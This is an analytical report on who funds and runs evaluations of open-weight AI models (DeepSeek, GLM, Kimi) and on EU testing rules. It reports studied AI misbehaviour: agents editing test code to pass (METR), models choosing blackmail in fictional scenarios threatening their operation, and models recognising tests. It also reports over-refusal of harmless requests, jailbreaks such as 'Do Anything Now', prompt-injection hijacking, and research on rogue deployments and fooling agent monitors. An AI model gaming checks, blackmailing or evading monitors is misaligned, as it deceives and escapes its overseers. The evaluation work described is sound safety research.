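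CAISI began in 2025 with a report on several DeepSeek models, including V3.1. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2025). Later tests focused more on hacking.

| Model | Tester | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | 2025 | Scored 36.7% on the hacking test CVE-Bench, against 65.6% for GPT-5 |
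| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American leaders |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Four to seven months behind closed models at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | Both | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well behind the strongest models |

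CAISI's description of Kimi K2 Thinking was less favourable than the model's scores. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. But Kimi scored almost 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each of two mathematics tests, its largest gains in the evaluation. On a second hacking test, Cybench, the two models tied at 40%.

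CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking on the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and the model's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are useful to anyone who wants to use the model for news or education, but a test based on one party's positions can't detect other political slants. CAISI included no such scores in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

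The GLM-5.2 report covers the model's safeguards and security as well as its abilities. CAISI (2026) completed it on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks.

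Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, the use of prompt injection to take over an agent. CAISI tested all three:

- **Malicious requests:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Exploit writing:** It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a harmful purpose.
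- **Biology:** It answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail.
- **Hijacking:** None of 31 public attacks worked. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to the model took more attempts than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed ones.

The first two results show how much a safeguard test depends on the wording of its questions. If CAISI had asked only the openly malicious ones, GLM-5.2 would have looked well protected.

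CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with weights altered to remove its refusals, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. UK AISI likewise made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities. Neither body's published work on GLM-5.2 therefore covers an attacker who retrains the model to be as dangerous as possible, a scenario OpenAI simulated with gpt-oss.

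Z.ai announced the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and released the weights later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's.

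Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The two government tests make Anthropic's conclusion about GLM-5.3's hacking ability more credible, but they don't confirm its figures on safeguards. The outside support matters because Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a rival's open-weight model.

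### Measuring the gap in months

CAISI and UK AISI both express the gap between models in months, but they calculate it differently. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

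pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be at the level of GPT-5, an American model eight months older.

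UK AISI compares models directly, and only on hacking. On its 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the same safeguards.

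The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2, which both matched to Opus 4.6 using different hacking tests. They disagree less about DeepSeek V4 Pro than they appear to. CAISI puts it eight months behind, while UK AISI includes it in the 4-to-7-month estimate, but that estimate fits the model only on the short tasks, where it matched a model five months older. On the network attack, it lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it came out.

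Both estimates are fairly uncertain. UK AISI has only eight expert-level tasks among its 70 short tasks, and it considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a model stalls partway through an attack, UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen.

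### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's technical report presents V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, largely because it used different tests.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
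| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |

CAISI developed PortBench and keeps it private, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is not public either. DeepSeek therefore can't repeat those tests, and readers can't judge whether the tasks are fair. CAISI says a model can't have learned the answers to private questions from its training data. That is a good reason to keep them private, especially since DeepSeek did best on public tests. Secrecy also can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek fell behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond too, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks.

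CAISI could also have chosen tests that made DeepSeek look bad. It says it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, it did not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the original set could still have been unbalanced. The report gives no date or public record of the commitment.

CAISI also gives equal weight to each of five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test it lists. That one test could therefore count as much as all three mathematics tests together, which lowers DeepSeek's rating. Equal weighting is reasonable, but other reasonable weightings would probably give a different number of months. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the GLM-5.2 report, where it found a gap of about six months, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

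CAISI has a strong answer to a third possible complaint, that it ran the model badly. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, and gave every model the same tools and token limits. But equal token limits ignore DeepSeek's low price. Someone with a fixed budget could buy far more attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro than with Opus 4.6, so the gap in what they could achieve may be smaller than eight months.

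CAISI's cost comparison raises a similar problem. To find a fair American comparison, CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. UK AISI instead compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. It found that DeepSeek cost an average of $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

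Both comparisons can be right. CAISI's rule excludes expensive American models by design, so its result shows that OpenAI sells a small model of similar ability at a similar price. It doesn't show how much a company that now pays for Claude Opus could save by switching. Still, it would be hard to call the comparison rigged against DeepSeek, since CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek is more cost-efficient than models of similar ability.

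### Budgets and legal basis

None of these published assessments gives its cost. NIST's official page about CAISI, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after its new name, gives no annual budget. British contract notices show some of UK AISI's outside spending, such as £2.3 million for running an evaluation fund, but not what it spends testing any one model.

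Computing was probably a small part of the cost. Renting a machine with eight B300 chips for all 22 days between GLM-5.2's release and the end of CAISI's assessment would cost about $38,000 at Runpod's price. CAISI may have used several machines, but it also had to pay the staff who built PortBench, the hijacking test and the private sets of harmful questions. It can reuse those tests on later models, so a permanent public team costs less per model than a series of separate contracts.

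Government status also let the assessors test American closed models with the outer safeguards off. This access requires the developers' cooperation, and most outside auditors could not buy it. Without it, the assessors could have compared Kimi K3's full ability only with the restricted versions of those models that the public uses.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain part of the agency. It became CAISSI in 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) describes in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. Two name changes in under two years show how easily an administration can alter the centre's public purpose, though they don't prove that its tests changed.

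UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither institute needs special legal power to test a released open-weight model, but CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test closed models.

### The choice of models and the missing American reports

CAISI's mandate openly treats American and adversaries' systems differently. It directs the centre to look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The wording of this task omits American systems, although a backdoor in an American open-weight model would be just as dangerous to its users. The mandate also includes comparing American and "adversary" systems, assessing the state of international competition and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

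The reports reflect the same priorities. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, while UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The GLM-5.2 report gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which are relevant to commercial competition but not to the model's safety. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Washington and Beijing spent the week of the Kimi K3 assessment's release arguing about whose models other countries should use. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, so CAISI's findings could also influence policy.

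CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of an American open-weight model. NIST's list of the centre's news includes the reports on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi K3 but none on an American open-weight release. However, the list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit others.

The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation includes OpenAI's gpt-oss only for comparison. Kimi scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks, and gpt-oss scored higher only on Cybench, by 49.5% to 40%. CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had improved on the best previous performance by an open-weight model, but mainly concluded that it lagged behind leading American models, which were closed. Kimi had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its first month. If CAISI had chosen models by how many people use them, the case for a full report on gpt-oss would have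 been much stronger.

There are still good reasons to concentrate on Chinese models. UK AISI chose the open-weight models most likely to lead in hacking at release, regardless of nationality, and both were Chinese. OpenAI had already paid for extensive tests of gpt-oss and invited outsiders to review its methods, whereas Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, so public money did more good on GLM-5.2. CAISI also published results that favoured Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

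CAISI's dependence on American developers is a more lasting problem. It needs their cooperation to test closed models with their safeguards removed, and NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government. A harsh report on an American company's open-weight model could make that company less willing to cooperate on its closed ones. Z.ai and Moonshot have no such leverage, because CAISI can download their models without their cooperation.

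## Donors and individual auditors: METR, SaferAI and Anzen Research

Donors can pay for tests that no developer or government has ordered. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss, gets most of its money from donations. It tested six Chinese open-weight models in 2025 and has since worked mainly on closed ones. SaferAI, a much smaller nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, and Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested several other Chinese models. In August 2026 Ajay Agarwal published an audit of Kimi K3 under the name Anzen Research, with no co-author and no mention of who paid.

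### METR's donors and the money it refuses

The many supporters METR names include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. Some of the money comes from governments. METR also lists UK AISI as a supporter, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

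METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By mid-August 2026, METR had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Donors have promised this money but may spread the payments over several years. Still, $71 million would buy more than a hundred audits at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their first level.

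METR has not accepted money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. As worded there, the rule does not cover investors in those companies, so it does not by itself answer Bak-Coleman's objection that donors may hold undisclosed stakes. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, and it promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove when it reports on a company.

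OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR model access and free tokens. METR calls these "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, but gives no dollar value for them. With its present funding, METR could probably buy much of what it needs to test released models, but it would need the developers' agreement to get access to unreleased ones.

### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

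In June 2025 METR published tests of four DeepSeek models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, measuring how long a task each could handle alone. METR calls this measure the time horizon: the length of a software task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Each model made 1,048 attempts, eight at each of 131 tasks, and METR added results from a set of very short tasks.

| Model | Released | Weights | Time horizon in minutes (range of uncertainty) |
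|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | Open | 2 (1–5) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Open | 5 (2–11) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | Closed | 29 (13–58) |
| o1 | December 2024 | Closed | 39 (18–82) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 18 (9–35) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 27 (14–51) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | Open | 23 (11–42) |
| o3 | April 2025 | Closed | 92 (46–169) |
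| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 31 (13–64) |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. That lag of roughly half a year is close to the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models' hacking skills through most of 2025. But METR's estimates have wide ranges. The range for DeepSeek-R1-0528 overlaps even with o3's, and the tests can't establish that the DeepSeek model was better than the first R1.

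METR also looked for cheating, because an agent can sometimes pass a software task by tampering with the program that scores it. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini flagged suspicious attempts, and staff read those flagged with the highest confidence. They confirmed 38 cases among the 6,288 attempts, 15 of them by DeepSeek-R1-0528. Most often, the agent wrote its answer to fit the test cases or edited the test code after being told not to.

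The main weakness was that METR staff spent only about one workday drawing out each model's abilities, less than they had spent on some earlier models. METR acknowledges that a better scaffold might have raised the scores considerably. It also warns that its set-up could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 later that summer, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR's report on the DeepSeek and Qwen tests describes no such help from the developers.

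METR also made little use of the public weights. It reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. METR had difficulty giving more tokens to Qwen2.5-72B, the one model that might have benefited from them, because the connection was so unreliable. It could have rented a few chips and run its own copy. METR reported no adversarial fine-tuning of the models or tests of their safeguards.

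### METR's closed-model work in 2026

METR's largest project in the first half of 2026 was its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used AI. The report concerns "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

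One researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic for this work, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar three-week test at OpenAI. In 2026 METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Drawing out the abilities of all six Chinese models took about six workdays, far less than the three weeks spent on one company's monitoring system, though measuring a time horizon is a different job from these.

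None of the evaluations METR lists among its 2026 updates covers an open-weight model, but the list may be incomplete, since it also omits the DeepSeek and Qwen tests. METR explains why it changed focus more clearly than why it left out particular models. For judging the risk that AI acts against its developer's wishes, it considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than testing one model at release. The projects it announced for the $71 million follow the same priorities and include risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents.

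That is a defensible use of donors' money, because the most capable systems are closed and their developers use them internally before anyone else can. But the four companies in the risk report are all American. METR can't study how Moonshot or Z.ai use AI internally without their cooperation, and testing their released weights may be the best an outsider can do. METR probably isn't held back from doing more of this testing by a lack of money.

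Working with companies also brings restrictions. For the risk report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. These terms were better than METR's for gpt-oss, when OpenAI had to approve its whole account. An evaluator that holds company secrets must pay to protect them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An auditor who works only with downloaded weights has far fewer secrets to protect.

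### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI works on methods and standards for managing AI risk. In 2026, it tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous work, a question METR's 2025 tests had left out. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

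SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The hacking results from CAISI and UK AISI make this plausible. But SaferAI's direct comparison with Opus 4.7 on hacking must be incomplete, because a test can't measure how well a model could do tasks it refuses.

The refusal result is harder to interpret because The Next Web's account gives neither the number of tasks nor their wording, and wording mattered a great deal in CAISI's tests of the same model. If SaferAI's tasks stated no harmful purpose, "refused none" shows how the model handles ambiguous professional work, but not how it would respond to everything a criminal might ask. Security researchers and biologists also need help with some dual-use tasks, so a model that refused all such tasks would be safer but much less useful.

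Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded from the test that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replied that the systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more, and pointed to his company's use of GLM-5.2 against the breach involving OpenAI's models. Papadatos called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. SaferAI is therefore both a tester and a participant in the dispute over open weights, which is a good reason to want the full task list and transcripts, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

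SaferAI has had much less money than METR. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, it said it would use another $300,000 to hire machine learning researchers and assistants and to start paying its founder and executive director, Siméon Campos, who had drawn no salary and lived on other grants. The leadership thought SaferAI could use more than €2 million in total. Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI* records a $100,000 grant through Manifund, in an entry marked as needing attention. Neither page connects the money to the GLM-5.2 test, and The Next Web names no funder for the test.

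A grant for general support lets an evaluator choose its own targets. But $100,000 is only a third of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a first-level audit, and SaferAI also had to pay for salaries and other research.

### Neo Research and models that recognise a test

Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum founded Neo Research, which tests Chinese models with methods first developed for Western ones. It used a version of an Anthropic test in which a model acts out a fictional story that threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 showed "evaluation awareness", or recognition that it was in a test, 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The closed model Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

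The article treats these scores as evidence that the models also changed their behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, so an evaluator has to measure both. The worry is still reasonable, because if a model behaves well only when it notices a test, a good result doesn't show how it will behave for a customer.

Neo Research also tried "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max resisted it. Such a test costs almost nothing, and DeepSeek's failure is informative because the company had years to prepare for this jailbreak.

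Neo Research's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability is less convincing. Neo Research put the model three to six months behind Claude Mythos, close to DeepSeek's own view. CAISI's overall estimate and UK AISI's simulated network attack both suggested a longer lag.

It is unclear who supports Neo Research. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, lists Clement Neo's affiliation as "Neo Research (SASH)", where SASH probably stands for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The affiliation doesn't show who paid for the computing or the salaries, and The Next Web's article doesn't name a funder either. Readers therefore can't check whether a developer, a rival or a government had a financial interest in the results.

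### Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) examined the model's behaviour to complement the British and American governments' assessment of its hacking ability. The audit appeared on 10 August, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. It covers harmful behaviour in fictional scenarios, honesty, refusals, persuasion, jailbreaks and knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Agarwal set no standard that Kimi K3 could pass or fail, so the work is an evaluation by Brundage and colleagues' definition.

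Agarwal ran the model in two configurations. In the first, Moonshot hosted it with reasoning turned on and its own filter active. In the second, the hosting company Together AI ran the official weights with reasoning turned off and no such filter.

| Measure | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Together AI, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
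| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts at persuasion about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts at persuasion on clearly harmful topics | 0% | 58% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Agarwal ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each configuration, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agarwal argues that any single figure for Kimi K3 would be misleading, and the results support this. In the other two scenarios, the model could leak information or let someone die, but it never did either. Among the models Agarwal ran for comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail 98% of the time, GPT-4o 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

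Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting together, so the design can't show why the two configurations gave different results. The filter clearly explains the refusals of harmless requests, since most of those prompts returned empty answers. It is less likely to explain the blackmail result. Agarwal read 100 reasoning traces by hand, apparently from the first configuration, so the filter had let the reasoning through, although it may have blocked some final answers. Running the public weights with reasoning on and no filter would have helped settle the question.

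Kimi K3 wrote in all 100 of those traces that it was in a test. In 42 it used the test's name, "agentic misalignment", and in 53 it mentioned Anthropic, which had published the test. Free public material made the audit affordable, but the model evidently recognized some of it. Recognizing the test did not determine how the model behaved. With reasoning off, it mentioned the test in 91% of the blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In the leaking scenario, it mentioned the test only 36% of the time and never leaked.

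The awareness figures also depend on who counts. GPT-5.4 found a statement of awareness in 93 of the 100 traces and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73, partly because both saw shortened texts. Agarwal was the only human reader, and a second would have made the count of 100 more convincing. Neo Research's percentages may be just as sensitive to the choice of judge.

The jailbreak results need similar caution. On a fixed set of harmful prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most robust of the four models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. But Struppek and colleagues, Superagent and Neo Research all found DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards easy to defeat with other attacks. A fixed public set is cheap to run but seems to be a poor guide to how well a model resists a determined attacker.

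Agarwal describes the audit as "public and reproducible" and states that all the logs are public, but according to a later passage, the public collection lacks Kimi K3's answers to the individual questions in the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tests. It does include the comparison models' answers. Outsiders therefore can't use the logs to check that Kimi K3 answered 88.9% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o. An appendix gives Kimi K3's score as 89.1%, based on five times as many answers, and the missing logs could explain the difference. Anyone can still repeat the tests on the public weights.

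Agarwal does not say who paid for the audit. Running Kimi K3 was probably inexpensive. The appendix lists roughly 20,000 responses. If each used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, they would have cost about $360 at the listed prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. One person could afford even five times that amount. The comparison models and the judges cost extra, and Agarwal's time was probably the largest expense.

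On 8 August Agarwal found that OpenAI had revoked the access key used in the audit, citing "prohibitive biological use". Agarwal had been sending biology questions to GPT-4o for comparison and using another OpenAI model to grade answers. The logs contain no responses that OpenAI refused or cut short because of the flag, so the revocation doesn't seem to have distorted the results. OpenAI had a plausible reason, since an auditor's questions about dangerous biology can look like an attacker's. But a larger evaluator with a contact at the company could probably have arranged permission first, or had the key restored quickly.

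### Donors' preferences and dependence on closed models

Donor money let METR and SaferAI test Chinese models without first finding a customer for the results. Z.ai was not paying for SaferAI's test, so SaferAI lost no money when Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2.

Donors also have influence, mostly over which organisations and projects exist. METR has enough supporters to survive the loss of one, and its donations through the website every.org are unrestricted. A small evaluator is more vulnerable to losing a donor. Manifund returns donors' pledges if a project misses its minimum goal, and the planned tests may then never happen. One Manifund appeal, *An independent open source safety benchmark for frontier LLMs and AI agents*, promises to take no money from the developers whose models it will test. This may attract donors, but it also rules out one of the few other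 sources of income.

Donors who worry about AI catastrophes will probably prefer evaluators who look for catastrophic risks. Auditors who work on more ordinary problems, such as flaws in the software that loads a model or harmful answers in less common languages, may then need other funders. METR's supporters are varied enough to reduce this problem, though METR will still spend its $71 million mainly on the risks named in its mission.

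Auditors of open-weight models can also still depend on closed-model companies. METR used an OpenAI model to detect cheating by DeepSeek's models, and Agarwal used OpenAI and Anthropic models to judge Kimi K3. If those companies withdraw access, the auditor can still run the model under test but may have to replace the judge partway through, which makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. Running an open-weight judge on the auditor's own machine would avoid this, but the auditor would have to pay to host two models and to have people check that the new judge grades as well as the old one.

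## What EU and US rules require, and who bears the cost

Hardly any of the developers, donors and companies in the cases so far were legally required to pay for outside tests. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. It imposes few requirements on most open-weight developers, but the developer of a very capable model must test it for severe risks, and an official code of practice calls for outsiders to take part. The US government has a voluntary review programme for new models, which reportedly excludes open-weight ones.

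### Duties that open models escape in the EU

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, developers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-weight developer is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, an accountancy firm's guide, adds that an exempt developer from outside the EU does not need a representative in the EU.

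A developer that publishes its model's weights can still lose the open-source exemption if the licence is restrictive. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives two examples from the Commission's guidelines: licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that make companies with many users get a separate licence.

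None of these duties involves an outside audit. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model is not dangerous in practice (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

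Open-weight developers lose their exemption when their model is classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds to excuse such a model. This makes sense because outsiders can partly make up for missing documents by studying the weights, but publishing the weights does not reduce the harm a malicious user could do with them.

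The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Act lets the developer's own staff do this testing, but the Code of Practice calls for outside testers.

### When the Code calls for an outside evaluator

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. According to extracts from the Commission's list collected by AI for Less Suffering, its signatories include IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI. All three release open-weight models. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and could try to convince it that the developer's own tests are enough.

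The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **A similar model:** The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has completed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. It must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and create no materially different danger.
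- **A failed search:** The developer looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models mainly helps established developers, because a newcomer has no earlier model of its own to use for comparison. A developer must know the older model in detail, and is presumed under the Code to know its own models well enough. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it relied on its gpt-oss study for gpt-oss-safeguard. To use a rival's model, a developer generally needs all the information that a full assessment would require, and public weights supply only part of that.

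The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because the Code sets no minimum fee. A developer that offers too little could fail to find an evaluator and release the model anyway. It would have to justify the missing evaluation, though, in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The Code also requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and to check whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, this effectively means adversarial fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A voluntary certificate such as IBM's does not replace this testing.

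### Who pays the developer's evaluator

The developer bears much of the cost. The Code requires it to give outside evaluators adequate computing, engineering support and time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The Code doesn't mention a fee for the evaluators' work, so a nonprofit such as METR could pay its staff with donations while the developer pays for the computing.

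Developers may pay evaluators, but the Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. An evaluator with many other contracts would probably qualify, but a small company that earned most of its income from one developer probably would not. The AI Office was still working out the details in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on how independent and how qualified these evaluators should be.

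After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this, and it costs the developer little because evaluators then usually pay for their own computing. But if the developer has also trained a version that refuses nothing, as OpenAI did, publishing only the finished model does not give evaluators that version.

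Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help with both duties. Under the Code, the Office "may provide support or resources", but it does not have to provide money.

### Tests at public expense

Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office test a model itself, either when a developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer has complied or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

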